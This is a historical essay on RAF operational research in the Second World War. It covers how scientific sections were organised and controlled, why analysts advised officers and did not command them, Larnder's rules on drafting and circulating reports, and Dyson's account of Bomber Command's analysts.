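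The section heads disagreed about whether the scientists should join the service. The head of Fighter Command's section thought that senior officers would usually listen to an expert who knew his job, and even take his advice. On this view a scientist had little to lose by joining, and joining would have settled persistent problems over pay, allowances, transport and compensation for injuries on active service.

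Overseas, the RAF gave its analysts uniforms and honorary commissions. Most of those involved thought uniform made it easier to move around a battle area. Other reasons for uniform were that officers in Egypt and India were not used to professional men of officer standing in civilian clothes, and that a scientist might be taken prisoner. The head of the Mediterranean section, who disliked uniform, denied that it brought the privileges and safeguards people expected. He thought a research worker should be a civilian on principle and wear uniform only when he had to.

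Schonland's case, however, supports giving analysts military rank, because his rank helped him deal with Montgomery's staff. But de Guingand also listened to him, and Ellis had promised him any member of the research group he wanted at short notice, so it is hard to say how much the rank itself helped. The American services, which copied much of the British system, also wanted civilian analysts.

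### A body without a head

The Air Ministry had an Operational Research Centre from October 1941, but it mainly exchanged information with similar groups in the United States and passed on reports that commands were willing to share. According to Larnder's paper, the Centre had no authority over the sections. Its meetings became less frequent, stopped after February 1943, and did not resume until January 1945.

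At first this weakness had an advantage, since no central office could come between a commander and his scientists. But by mid-1943 the lack of coordination was causing problems. The Air Ministry's history quotes a remark that Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had led the prewar committee on air defence, made in another context. He described a body that was healthy enough but had "no head to control its overall rate of activity and growth". Lord Cherwell could not fill that role, because he was the prime minister's personal adviser and did not run the sections.

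The history's example is planned flying and maintenance, the study of how to get more flying hours from the same aircraft and mechanics. Cecil Gordon led this work at Coastal Command. Fighter Command's section began its own manpower studies in early 1942 with visits to eight stations. In July 1943 it sent observers to a Mosquito night-fighter squadron to note, every quarter of an hour, what each maintenance man was doing. The two sections worked on closely related problems, but nobody had the authority to combine their efforts or apply the results across the RAF. That began to change at the start of 1944, when Gordon moved to the Air Ministry.

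Sections abroad had more basic problems. Their heads felt that the Air Ministry should have done more to explain what a section was for and to set how many staff it needed, particularly in the Mediterranean. The Middle East section could have helped most during the air operations in preparation for the Battle of El Alamein in late 1942, but it reached full strength only after the battle. A central office with the power to move scientists might have reinforced it sooner, though scientists were in short supply.

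The Ministry of Aircraft Production filled part of the gap. Its Director of Scientific Research increasingly coordinated the sections with TRE and the other scientific staffs. One of his deputies, R. S. Capon, recruited scientists for the sections and kept them in touch with the laboratories. The history describes Capon's work as valuable. But under this arrangement, the ministry that made the equipment also did much of the central work for the people who judged it.

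### Who should control the scientists?

In the summer of 1943, Tizard told the Chief of the Air Staff, the head of the RAF, that the Air Ministry was the only service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. The Admiralty had Blackett, and the Army Council had Ellis. The Air Staff, the senior officers who directed the RAF's operations, agreed that it needed a scientist of high standing to lead operational research in the ministry and the commands. He would answer first to the Vice-Chief of the Air Staff and would not sit on the Air Council, the ministry's governing body.

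The officers expected the Ministry of Aircraft Production to object, because it had been the RAF's chief source of technical advice, so they stressed that the new adviser would deal mainly with the scientific side of operations. The RAF could discuss requirements, development or supply with the ministry without going through him. Sir George Thomson, professor of physics at Imperial College, took up the post on 8 November 1943. In January 1944 a Deputy Directorate of Science replaced the Operational Research Centre and gave Thomson a few able scientists for his own investigations.

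The ministry's Director of Scientific Research objected anyway. He pointed out that all the scientists in the RAF's sections had come from his ministry, which had already provided the Air Staff with an adviser on radar and radio, Sir Robert Watson-Watt. He also thought Thomson's duties overlapped with his own. He concluded that his ministry, as the "producer" responsible for researching, developing and making new equipment, should appoint and control all the scientists working for the Air Ministry.

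He had reason to complain about the overlap, and the sections would hardly have existed without his ministry's recruits. But supplying the scientists did not entitle the ministry to direct what they studied. Under his plan, analysts who measured how badly a radar set performed over Germany would have reported to the organisation that produced it.

The Air Staff rejected the claim, though on somewhat different grounds. It argued that operational research was more than technical advice, and that the ministry's scientists were not qualified to help with many problems of operations and supply. It also said that making sections responsible to their commanders-in-chief was alien to the ministry's system of control, and that the ministry had no exclusive right to advise the RAF and no right to control any part of it. It conceded only that the sections would have to draw their staff from the ministry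 for as long as the war lasted, so a ministry representative would work at the Air Ministry to handle recruitment.

The argument from competence was strong. Coastal Command's analysts had to know how long a U-boat stayed visible, and Bomber Command's had to know how crews bombed in practice. Designing equipment required neither kind of knowledge. But the ministry could have answered that argument by hiring people who understood operations. Those people would still have been judging their employer's products, so the conflict of interest is the better reason for the rule, though the Air Staff relied on it less.

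The two sides put off the question of control until the end of the war, in the summer of 1945. They then settled it largely as proposed by Sir John Slessor, the former head of Coastal Command who was now the Air Council member responsible for personnel. The Air Ministry's scientific adviser would advise on "user" aspects of equipment, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production would advise on "producer" aspects, meaning research, development and production. The advisers on each side were to keep in close touch.

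They would have needed to, because many problems involved both operations and equipment. Williams's advice on depth charges, for instance, came from studying attacks but depended on a new firing device. The division between the two was more useful for deciding who controlled the analysts than for sorting problems.

It also changed the RAF's own arrangements. The scientific adviser was now to control all the research sections in the Air Ministry and the commands, which is hard to reconcile with Larnder's statement that a section answered only to its commander-in-chief. The Air Staff had kept the makers from controlling the sections and had finally given the sections a head, but this somewhat weakened the commanders' authority over them.

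The new power had little practical effect at first, because Thomson had resigned in December 1944 and the Air Staff took until 1946 to choose a permanent successor. It appointed H. R. Hulme, an astronomer who had followed Blackett as head of naval operational research. By then the division of duties was ending, since the Ministry of Supply absorbed the Ministry of Aircraft Production early that year.

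## Why did the analysts advise and not decide?

Officers made the decisions at a headquarters, no matter who controlled its scientists. The scientists might recommend a depth setting or a search pattern, but the commander or one of his staff officers decided whether to order it and answered for the result. According to the Air Ministry's official history, senior scientists held posts from which they could strongly influence operations, but they "rarely, if ever" did more than advise.

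Slessor called operational research essential to any modern air force. He thought the scientist's habit of objective analysis was as valuable in tactics as in technical matters, and he did not expect officers to match it, because they had much else to think about. But he thought "strategy by slide rule" could only supplement the judgment that officers gained from years of study and from experience of war. He also pointed out that every calculation about a weapon depends on the people using it, and that officers were trained to know how those people would react to fear, fatigue and discomfort.

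The analysts could study some of those human limits too. In a 1940 report on the radar chain, Fighter Command's scientists asked designers to pay more attention to operators' comfort, since small details of the equipment affected how well people concentrated. Slessor's other point, about experience, is harder to answer. Before the war, some of the same scientists had compared themselves with RAF staff who had worked at radar screens for two or three hours a day over six months. They found the RAF staff were better operators.

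### Advising and doing at Fighter Command

The line between advice and action was less clear in the early days at Fighter Command. Its headquarters had a filter room, where staff combined readings from several radar stations into a single track for each group of aircraft. Until there were enough trained officers, the scientists kept a continuous watch there. The stations were poor at measuring height, so the scientists stood beside the staff and supplied heights, or did that part of the job themselves. In one case the readings for a German Dornier conflicted, and one put it at 5,000 feet. The scientist on watch settled on 18,000 feet, and fighters found the aircraft there.

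The section's scientists did a good deal of operational work, which they usually handed to RAF staff later. When the command revised its battle orders in 1940, one of them, G. A. Roberts, wrote almost all of the passages on operations room duties. Another ran the training of plotters until the RAF took it over that February. But the scientists did not command forces or set policy, and they had to persuade someone when they wanted a policy changed.

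For example, the analysts wanted every radar station to shut down for an hour a day for maintenance. This would open a gap in Britain's warning system, but they argued that the maintenance would more than make up for it by preventing random failures. The change would be worthwhile if it cut unplanned downtime by more than an hour a day on average. A smaller cut could be enough if the stations chose a quiet hour.

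The clearest example of a finding leading to a decision at Fighter Command began in early 1942, when two of the scientists joined the headquarters of No. 11 Group, which ran most of the fighter operations over northern France. German radar gave the defending fighters early warning of British formations. The scientists concluded that the filter room's tracks were too late and too inaccurate to give British pilots a similar advantage. They proposed a separate radar station for directing fighters, with better equipment for measuring height.

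In May 1942 Sir Sholto Douglas, the commander-in-chief, ordered immediate improvements, and the experimental station received the highest priority. It had to follow up to six formations at once, 90 miles or more from the English coast, to within two miles in position and 1,000 feet in height. The scientists found a site at Appledore in Kent and helped TRE, the radar laboratory, set up the station. It was working by June and beginning to control fighter sweeps by the end of the year. The section contributed the idea and much of the work, but it could not have put its own project ahead of everyone else's.

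### Blackett's advice to advisers

Blackett gave his fullest account of the adviser's position in "Operational Research", a 1950 article that, according to INFORMS, appeared in the first issue of *Operational Research Quarterly*. He wanted analysts to watch executives make decisions and ask them why, so that the analysts could work out for themselves which problems were worth studying. He thought analysts should recommend an action only if they would take it themselves in the executive's place. If they were not that convinced, he preferred silence to "academic doubt".

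Scientists had been studying military operations by watching them since before the war. In the 1939 air exercises, Roberts and two colleagues sat in the operations rooms of fighter groups and observed how the controllers used radar information. The RAF adopted most of their recommendations at once. Roberts had started by studying the telephone circuits and equipment, and he ended up studying the whole job of the officer in charge.

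Freedom to choose problems was more controversial. Sir Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, counted work as operational research only if those responsible for the operations had requested it. His definition would exclude the report on the bombing of Caen, which two army analysts wrote on their own initiative. Larnder's 1943 terms fall between Watson-Watt's position and Blackett's, since a section could raise new subjects but the commander-in-chief set its scope. Blackett's version seems the most useful of the three, because an officer can only ask about problems he has noticed. Coastal Command's air staff had not noticed that an average obscured the U-boats they had the best chance of sinking.

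The analysts were not free to overrule the officers they advised. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett denied that operational research meant a bright scientist "telling the experts what to do", where the experts are the officers. He described a slow and careful inquiry by scientists who had immersed themselves in the atmosphere of a command.

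Blackett's method also left room for the officer's decision. In his 1943 paper, "Notes on the Methodology of Operational Research", he treated the result of an operation as a quantity Y that depends on many variables. Calculating Y from first principles was usually hopeless, because there were too many variables and too few data. So he started from an operation already under way and estimated how much Y would change if one variable, X, changed a little. This is the partial derivative ∂Y/∂X.

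Williams's formula for U-boat sightings predicts, for instance, that if 1,000 hours of flying produced 30 sightings, another 100 hours under the same conditions will produce about three more. The analyst can give the commander that number. Whether three sightings are worth 100 hours depends on what else the crews could do with the time and how much the commander values each result.

Blackett applied his test of conviction to himself. He later recalled that before his group at the Admiralty recommended larger convoys, he asked himself whether he would send his own children across the Atlantic in a large convoy rather than a small one, and decided that he would.

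### Larnder's figures and the squadrons for France

The best-known story about an analyst's influence on a major decision comes from May 1940. German armies had broken into France, and the French government wanted more British fighter squadrons. Sir Hugh Dowding, commander-in-chief of Fighter Command, wanted to keep them at home. According to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter from an official history of Britain's home defence, the fighter force had 57 squadrons that spring, six of them in France. That left 51 at home, and Dowding's minimum was hardly less than 52.

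Dowding asked Larnder's section for figures. The analysts made a few rough calculations of how soon the command would stop being an effective force if it kept losing aircraft as fast as it was in France. The Air Ministry's history describes the mathematics as very simple and the figures for losses and replacements as very crude.

Such a calculation needs only four numbers. If a force has S aircraft, loses L a day, receives R a day and becomes ineffective below M, it will last (S − M) ÷ (L − R) days. For illustration, a force that has 600 fighters, loses 25 a day, receives 10 a day and becomes ineffective below 300 will last 300 ÷ 15 = 20 days. An error of five a day in the estimated losses would change the answer to 15 or 30 days. So even crude figures could show that the losses were unsustainable, but not the date on which the force would fail.

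Whether and how Dowding used the calculations is less certain. The Air Ministry's history says he "presumably used" them to support his own judgment. According to an obituary of Larnder, who died in 1981, Larnder prepared graphs the night before, and Dowding used them to persuade Churchill, who was inclined to help the French. In his despatch, printed in The Gazette, Dowding wrote that he asked to appear before the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers directing the war, and that to his "inexpressible relief" his arguments prevailed. He did not mention graphs there.

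In his introduction to Dowding's *Battle of Britain Despatch*, the historian Sebastian Cox doubts even that Dowding was the decisive figure. The Cabinet minutes show that Sir Cyril Newall, the Chief of the Air Staff, did most of the talking. Newall also had more influence, as the government's chief adviser on air matters. Cox doubts that Dowding could have won if Newall had argued against him.

The decision also did not last. Dowding appeared on 15 May, and the next day, without him, the War Cabinet agreed to send the equivalent of four more squadrons and possibly two after that. The same day, Dowding wrote to the Air Ministry asking for a minimum number of home squadrons and a policy of sending no more fighters to France once that limit was reached, according to the RAF Museum's *Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding’s “No more fighters to France” letter*. Cox credits Newall with defeating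 the War Cabinet's new plan. Newall substituted a shuttle service, in which Hurricane squadrons flew to France and returned to England.

The scientists did not change Dowding's mind either. In July 1939, before the war began, he had warned the Air Ministry that a plan to earmark six more squadrons for France would gravely endanger the defence of Britain. Larnder's figures gave him a numerical argument for something he already believed. This was useful, and close to what Blackett would promise in his memorandum the following year, but the popular version of the story exaggerates its importance.

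The obituary adds that the Battle of Britain proved Dowding right. Cox answers that Dowding took too narrow a view of strategy. If more squadrons could have stopped the German breakthrough at Sedan, sending them would have been the best way to defend Britain, because the Luftwaffe would not have gained airfields in France. The right choice depended on whether the French front could still be saved. Newall was responsible for judging that, and he could not determine it from a calculation of Fighter Command's losses.

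### What the rule achieved

Commanders had little reason to fear a scientist who could not give orders. Harris, Douglas and Slessor, along with Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who also led Fighter Command, wanted operational research to continue in peacetime, and Harris wrote that fighting a modern war without it would be "unthinkable". Their support is consistent with the view that commands accepted advisers because advisers threatened nobody's authority, but it doesn't prove it, since no command tried giving its scientists executive power. An advisory role also did not always reassure people. The army's branch heads had resisted Darwin when he only had permission to suggest ways of fighting.

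Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who led Bomber Command's Pathfinder Force, complained that the scientists tended to start with preconceived ideas and then try to prove them, whether or not they were right. He thought a scientist determined to prove something was extremely hard to stop. If he was right, that is a good reason to leave the decision to someone else. But officers had preconceived ideas too, and Bennett's remark gives no reason to think that scientists were worse.

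The rule also kept responsibility clear. If the squadrons had stayed at home and France had fallen without them, the War Cabinet and Newall would have had to answer for it, and nobody could have blamed Larnder for his calculations. The rule helped the research too, because an analyst who had ordered a new tactic would later have to measure how well it worked, and would want a flattering answer, as a laboratory would when judging its own bombsight.

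### Advice that nobody had to take

A commander could ignore his scientists without breaking any rule, and if he was wrong, other people suffered for it. In February 1943 the War Cabinet's committee on the U-boat war received a paper on the value of aircraft to convoys. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) estimates that one Liberator, a long-range American bomber, saved about 16 merchant ships, and compares this with what 45 bombing sorties over Germany by the same type would have achieved. The 1943 paper soon met political opposition. Critics disparaged it as "slide rule strategy", close to the phrase Slessor used, and Blackett remarked that Whitehall had "an allergy to arithmetic".

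The naval and air staffs then worked through the argument and called again for more aircraft, this time in a paper of their own. This is probably the best wartime example for answering the objection. An adviser who loses an argument can still convince people with more authority, who will then make the case for him. But persuasion takes time, and ships without air cover were at risk in the meantime.

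If the advice had been binding, the analysts would have had to decide questions their calculations couldn't settle. The Liberator paper could estimate how many ships an aircraft would save, but comparing ships saved with damage to German cities required a judgment about how to win the war. The officers could reasonably have been required to give their reasons for rejecting a finding. They would still have made the decision, but it would have been harder for them to dismiss the arithmetic with a phrase.

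### Whose aims did the analysts serve?

The usefulness of Blackett's derivative depends on the choice of Y. If a command measures itself by sightings, its analysts will look for ways to increase them, even when some other result matters more. In May 1940 Larnder's section took the survival of Fighter Command as its measure because that was Dowding's responsibility. Even if its figures were sound, they may have favoured one side of an argument about the whole war.

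Blackett's insistence on asking why partly addresses this problem. An analyst who asks an officer to explain a decision may discover that the officer is pursuing the wrong aim, and an analyst who is free to choose problems can then study the matter. But Blackett's test of conviction makes the problem worse, because an analyst who imagines himself in the commander's place is likely to adopt the commander's aims along with his responsibilities. Larnder's statement that a section's paramount duty was to its command gives analysts even more reason to accept those aims. When the interests of two commands conflicted, the government needed scientists who worked for neither, and the February 1943 paper went to a committee that could at least consider both uses of the aircraft.

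### When should an analyst keep quiet?

Blackett disliked academic doubt for a sensible reason. A commander has to act by a certain hour, and a scientist who lists everything that might be wrong with the data does not help him choose. If this happens often, the commander will stop asking for advice. Having to speak with conviction also makes the scientist decide what he believes before he takes up the commander's time.

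Blackett's advice causes trouble when a warning is uncertain but serious. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that a new fuse is faulty, and that a faulty fuse would waste 100 attacks before anyone noticed. The expected waste is 0.2 × 100 = 20 attacks. If withdrawing the fuse would lose the equivalent of 30 attacks, he would not withdraw it if he were the commander. On a strict reading of Blackett's advice, he should then say nothing.

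But a trial of the fuse might use up only five attacks, and in the commander's place the analyst would certainly order one. So by Blackett's test the analyst should often speak, provided that he counts "find out more" as an action. The operational experiments Blackett proposed in his memorandum support this reading.

This doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. The commander usually knows better than the analyst how much would be lost through a test or a delay. If the analyst wrongly puts the loss from the test at 25 attacks, he will keep quiet about a danger that the commander would have wanted to investigate. By staying silent, he in effect makes the decision himself, which the rule against executive authority was supposed to prevent. The analyst would do better to report the doubt briefly, with its rough probability and the way to resolve it that would lose the least.

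Larnder's overnight figures were crude, but Dowding was better off having them. Analysts elsewhere also gave useful advice despite their doubts. After the campaign in Burma, the RAF's scientists concluded that air support for the army had been important but was not solely responsible for the outcome, since Japanese morale had also suffered from the failure of the attack on India and the approaching end of the war in Europe. They still recommended that the air force make one concentrated attack on a position rather than several small ones, and that troops be ready to move in as soon as it ended.

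## How frankly could the analysts write, and who could read it?

A scientist who found that his own command was doing something badly had to decide how bluntly to say so and who should read his report. Harold Larnder moved from Fighter Command at the end of 1942 to take over Coastal Command's section. On 9 June 1943 he set out rules for this in a paper on the section's reports. The Air Ministry's history reprints the paper as an appendix.

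He wrote that he wanted to clarify how the section prepared and distributed its reports, especially those sent outside the command. He did not mention any incident that prompted this. One likely reason is that he now had many junior scientists who needed common rules. Another is that Coastal Command was defending its Bay of Biscay patrols against critics elsewhere, so anything its scientists wrote could help either side.

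Much of the analysts' advice never became a report. They answered questions in conversation or in a note on a file, and supplied figures for papers that officers were writing. Larnder expected a report when an officer asked for one, when the analysts felt a subject needed one, or when several small studies would be more useful together.

### Frankness in a draft

Larnder let the scientists word a draft forcefully and criticise almost anything the command did, provided that only the command would read it. He compared this freedom to that of a court jester, who could say things to a king that would have been an offence from anyone else. The scientists were to use it occasionally and never abuse it.

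Blackett also wanted the analysts to consult officers twice, early in an investigation and again while drafting. A long draft needed a summary of why and how they had done the work, how reliable the findings were, and what they concluded and recommended. If they wanted the command to act, they were to estimate what it would gain. Before the draft went to a senior officer, the branches it concerned attached their comments, unless that officer had given other instructions. He could then read the criticism and the reply together.

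The rules were stricter for a report that the section wanted to circulate:

1. The section sent the draft to the branch most concerned, suggested who should receive it, and asked the branch to draft a covering letter.
2. The section and the branch agreed on the wording of both the report and the letter.
3. The commander-in-chief gave final approval, or the Senior Air Staff Officer did so in his absence.
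4. Only then did the section make copies and send them out.

This approval procedure applied inside the command as well as outside it. So the analysts could write frankly in drafts for senior officers, but a squadron would see only a version that headquarters had approved.

The comments could protect a unit from the scientists' mistakes. Early in 1942 the section compared the ranges at which different squadrons' radar sets detected targets. The squadrons flew at different heights, so the analysts converted every range to its equivalent at 1,000 feet, using the accepted theory that range grows with the square root of height. A contact at 12 miles from 4,000 feet therefore counted as 12 ÷ √4 = 6 miles. On this measure No. 502 Squadron did considerably worse than the others, although it was the only one properly trained for night work in the Bay. Within six weeks the command withdrew it from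 operations to give it new equipment.

The analysts later found that above about 500 to 1,000 feet, radar range grew much more slowly than the theory predicted, so their conversion had been unfair to any squadron that usually flew high. No. 502's radar may well have been as poor as it looked, but an officer who knew the squadrons' habits could have questioned the comparison before anyone acted on it.

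Larnder thought that if a scientist had consulted officers properly, they should have little to add to his report except their agreement. An author could get that agreement by answering every objection, which would improve the report, or by dropping whatever the branch disliked, which Larnder's rules did nothing to prevent.

### An argument the scientists won

The section had recently shown that it could contradict the Air Staff and still persuade them. At the end of 1942 the Air Staff wanted to make attacks on U-boats deadlier with a larger bomb, while the scientists wanted more small bombs in each stick, the row of charges an aircraft dropped in one attack.

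Photographs taken during attacks showed that aim was the more urgent problem. Crews claimed to be accurate to about 20 yards along the line of attack and 10 yards to the side, and the Air Staff thought this reasonable. The photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line and roughly half that to the side. On average, the middle of the stick fell about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Crews were allowing too much for the U-boat's forward movement, and the command's own instructions and training had stressed aiming ahead.

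The scientists recommended increasing the gap between charges from 36 to 100 feet. At the old spacing, six charges dropped by an aircraft cover 180 feet, or 90 feet on either side of the middle, so an error of 55 yards (165 feet) puts them all on the same side of the point they should have straddled. At the new spacing they cover 500 feet, and the same error leaves charges on both sides. Wider gaps also make it easier for a U-boat to escape between two explosions, so the best spacing depends on the actual size of the errors.

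The section calculated that the change would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 percent. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943 and issued the scientists' report under its own authority as a tactical memorandum, even though the finding reflected badly on headquarters as well as on the crews. Larnder wrote his rules three months later, so he had good reason to believe that frank criticism in private could work.

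### One finding, two versions

Without special permission, a report could leave the command only with a covering letter from the Air Staff. Larnder called this a sound ruling, because a letter of support would usually give the findings more weight with officers and scientists elsewhere. If the Air Staff would not support the findings, he thought the section should consider itself to have failed, because it had not convinced its own command on an important point.

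Larnder imagined a case in which outsiders might need a separate version of a report. An investigation into a piece of equipment shows the best way to use it, and also that Coastal Command has consistently used it poorly. Larnder thought other commands should learn the best method, but that "no good will be served" by telling them about the poor use. He therefore thought the section should rewrite the report so that nobody outside Coastal Command could deduce the poor use.

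The analysts had reached a similar finding about Coastal Command's radar the year before. The radar laboratory, TRE, had a theory that aircraft would detect U-boats at longer range the higher they flew, up to a limit. Its trials tended to confirm this, and the Air Staff based their policy on it. Some squadrons objected that at heights such as 5,000 feet, echoes from the sea spread out so far that they hid the U-boats. The analysts studied operational results and found that the best height was the one where the detection range most exceeded the range of the sea echoes. With the radar then in use, flying above 2,000 feet brought little or no gain, and the best height was lower still in rough seas.

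TRE and the headquarters' Signals Branch disputed this until the autumn of 1942, so the laboratory already knew about the mistake. But another command that received a report written under Larnder's rule would have learned to fly at 2,000 feet or below without learning that a respected laboratory's theory had misled a headquarters, or that the crews had noticed the trouble. Both facts would have helped it avoid the next mistake of the same kind.

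The omission could also mislead people who had to judge the equipment. In the earlier example of the section's sightings formula, aircraft with a search width of 5 miles should have made 30 sightings. If poor use of the radar cut the width to 3 miles, they would make only 18. An official in London who knew of the 18 sightings but not the poor use might conclude that the radar was bad or that there were fewer U-boats than the Admiralty thought. He might then send the next radar sets or aircraft elsewhere, and the secrecy would have harmed Coastal Command itself.

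Larnder's rule is defensible because the analysts depended on officers and crews for photographs, forms and explanations. If a branch expected every failure it admitted to reach the Air Ministry or a rival command, it would have good reason to admit less, and the analysts would then have fewer findings to share with anyone.

But Larnder's paper described a less drastic way to protect the command. A commander-in-chief could ask the Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre to send a report only to readers he had approved. Larnder did not consider this for his example, but a full account of the poor use could have gone to two or three people who needed it without becoming common knowledge in the RAF.

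### What the squadrons read

In 1941 Blackett wanted aircrews to read the sections' periodic reports, with secrecy as the only limit. Under Larnder's rules, the Centre also normally gave reports a very wide circulation while watching for breaches of security, but a commander had to clear each report first. This gave the command a veto, which it could use to avoid embarrassment.

Fighter Command's section came closer to what Blackett had wanted. At the end of 1941 it analysed the command's night intruder operations, in which British fighters looked for German aircraft over enemy territory. It repeated the analysis in April 1942 and then monthly until the end of 1944. The summaries went mainly to the intruder squadrons and group headquarters. They covered casualties, combats and success in finding targets, and the early diagrams emphasised how seldom crews met an enemy aircraft. The crews presumably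 knew this from their own flights, but the summaries showed them that other squadrons had the same experience.

The same section also sent evidence of poor performance outside the command. It made films from camera footage of air combats, added titles pointing out good and bad shooting, and distributed them to other theatres of war. According to the Air Ministry's history, the films were of great value in training. The share of Fighter Command's combats that destroyed an enemy aircraft rose from 15 percent in 1942 to 50 percent in 1944. The films were only one part of the scientists' contribution to this rise, and according to the history, much of the credit belongs to the Training Branch.

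These films are evidence against Larnder's claim that no good could come of showing other commands one's mistakes. They do not fully refute it, because a pilot who misjudged his range embarrassed headquarters much less than a policy that sent every crew to the wrong height.

Useful findings did travel a long way. Scientists with the Strategic Air Force in Calcutta passed on lessons from sections elsewhere and wrote articles for a group's navigation bulletin. The first report of the Australian air force's section, in April 1944, brought together what analysts had learned about bombing accuracy in Europe and the Mediterranean. The section must have had access to many reports from other commands, though it could not have known what those commands had removed from them.

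### Did commands suppress reports?

Documented cases of Coastal Command holding back a report, or rewriting one to hide a failure, are hard to find. Larnder called his example "easy to imagine", so he may never have had to apply the rule. But a successful rewrite would leave little evidence, because the outside version was meant to look complete. If the section did agree to soften a report, it might not have thought this worth recording in its postwar account, on which the Air Ministry's history relies.

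The evidence from Bomber Command is not much better. Wakelam (2020) notes in *Harris's Scientists* that historians of the bombing campaign cite the section's reports extensively, but that how the scientists worked is not widely known. Readers cannot tell from a finished report what its author wrote in the first draft.

Freeman Dyson suspected that commands restricted contact between scientists as well as the circulation of papers. He told Web of Stories that Bomber Command's section had no communication at all with Blackett, and that this was "clearly not accidental", because the scientists at the Admiralty and Coastal Command were highly critical of the bombing. The Air Ministry's history, however, describes close contacts among the sections of the home commands. Both accounts could be accurate, because the contacts may have been among senior scientists. They met on committees, including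 the prime minister's committee on the U-boat war, and in 1943 Sir Charles Darwin chaired a few semi-official meetings of scientific advisers at the Royal Society. A junior analyst like Dyson would not have been invited to these, and might have heard nothing of what Dickins learned there.

At such meetings, a section head could mention what his command would not let him circulate. This was an unreliable substitute for a report, because he would have risked his commander's trust and his listeners could not have checked his figures.

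Larnder's rules were least suitable when people outside had to choose between commands, as they did over the patrols in the Bay of Biscay. Williams had argued in 1942 that the patrols could do serious damage to the U-boats, and his conclusions helped Coastal Command against its critics when the government's committee discussed the patrols in March 1943. The scientists were largely right. Between May and the first week of August, the patrols sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22, although crews never found U-boats at night as efficiently as the section had predicted. But if Williams had concluded that the patrols wasted aircraft, a commander-in-chief applying Larnder's rules could have kept that report from the committee.

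## Which findings did Bomber Command ignore, and why?

Freeman Dyson, who joined Bomber Command's section in July 1943, aged 19, made the best-known complaint that a command ignored its own analysts. In *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), he wrote that the section missed some discoveries and failed to press others, and that thousands of airmen might have lived if it had done better.

The RAF had set up the section under Basil Dickins in September 1941, a month after a government study of night photographs showed how few crews were getting near their targets. Its two main groups studied the success of raids, under B. G. Peters, and the loss of bombers, under Reuben Smeed. Dyson worked in Smeed's group. The commander who asked for the section had wanted more "bombs on the target per aircraft lost", and the section continued to use this ratio as its usual measure of efficiency.

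Dyson told the story from memory, in interviews recorded in 1998 and again in his article. In Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, he said the section had about 50 people at its peak. In the article, he said it had about 30, working alongside as many members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. This difference doesn't discredit his account of his own work, but it is a reason for caution about figures that only he gives.

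### Did experience keep crews alive?

A tour was 30 operations, and Bomber Command usually lost about 5 percent of its aircraft on a major raid. If the risk was the same on every operation, a crew's chance of finishing a tour was 0.95³⁰ = 0.21, close to the 25 percent that Dyson gives. The command told crews that their chances improved once they had survived the first few operations.

Dyson tested this with a method he had worked out for Monica, a radar in the bomber's tail that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up behind. He could not simply compare loss rates with and without Monica. The command had fitted it mostly to Halifaxes, which had higher loss rates than Lancasters but flew on less dangerous operations. So he did the following:

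1. He divided the records by operation and type of aircraft, so that one group might be the Lancasters sent to Berlin on a particular night.
2. In each group he calculated how many Monica aircraft he would expect among the missing if the device made no difference.
3. He subtracted this from the number actually missing, and calculated the variance, which measures how far chance alone could move the result.
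4. He added up the differences and the variances over all the groups.

Suppose 40 out of 100 Lancasters carried Monica and five of the 100 went missing. The expected number of missing Monica aircraft is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the variance is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 95/99 = 1.15. One group provides very little evidence about the device, but if it has a real effect, the differences between actual and expected losses accumulate over many raids.

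For Monica, the total was slightly above zero, well within the range of chance. Dyson concluded that the device was worthless and that crews were right to switch it off, as they usually did. But that habit weakens his conclusion, because many crews in his Monica group weren't using the device.

Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews in the same way and again found no difference. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how small an effect he could have detected. Suppose each group was like the example above, with 40 experienced crews out of 100, and experience cut a crew's risk by a fifth. Over 100 groups, about 174 experienced crews would be missing instead of the expected 200. Chance would typically shift the total by about 11, so Dyson would probably have noticed the effect. Over 20 groups, about 35 would be missing instead of 40, and he could easily have overlooked it.

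Dyson wrote that his result contradicted official dogma and that the command never accepted it. But the section had told the command the opposite of what he found. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, its analysts looked at the pilots who had gone missing. According to the Air Ministry's history, those who had made fewer than three trips as second pilot or on easier "fresher" operations lasted about two operations against main targets. Those who had made six lasted about eight. The command then gave all Halifax pilots extra training flights, two or three sorties as second pilot and two minelaying operations before they captained an aircraft on a major raid. When Nos. 4 and 5 Groups asked for further studies, the section again named inexperience as the main contributor to losses.

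Dyson's method was better because he compared crews on the same raid, which avoided a problem in the Halifax study. That study covered only missing pilots, so any who had joined their squadrons recently must have had short careers. If squadrons had lately cut the number of practice trips, these pilots would have had few trips and short careers even if the trips did no good. Both results could still be right if practice prevented beginners' mistakes in 1942 and German fighters later found a way to kill expert crews just as easily.

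Headquarters therefore had conflicting advice from the same section and had already changed its training in response to the earlier advice. The Air Ministry's chapter on Bomber Command doesn't mention Dyson's result, so we have only his recollection of how the command received it. He also blamed himself for not taking the result seriously enough.

### The Lancaster's escape hatch

In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, another of the 1998 recordings, Dyson said that only about 12 percent of the men in stricken British bombers baled out, against about 50 percent of the Americans. He blamed escape hatches that were too small. Mike O'Loughlin, who shared his office, had discovered the problem and campaigned for larger hatches, but had not succeeded by the end of the war.

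The section's figures largely support Dyson. It found that 11 percent of missing Lancaster crewmen survived as prisoners, compared with 17 percent for Stirlings and 29 percent for Halifaxes. Dyson wrote elsewhere that about 1 percent of the men shot down got back to Britain. Adding that to the 11 percent for Lancasters gives his 12 percent, so he probably remembered the Lancaster figure and applied it to British bombers in general.

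His comparison with the Americans is less useful, because they flew different aircraft and bombed by day. Comparing the Lancaster with the Halifax is fairer. Of the 700 men in a hundred lost Lancasters, 77 would become prisoners. At the Halifax's rate, 203 would, which is 126 more. The hatch can't account for all 126. The analysts thought that the Lancaster's narrow fuselage made it hard to reach the exit, that the aircraft might be more likely to break up in the air, and that it flew higher, which made escape harder for men who had taken off their oxygen masks.

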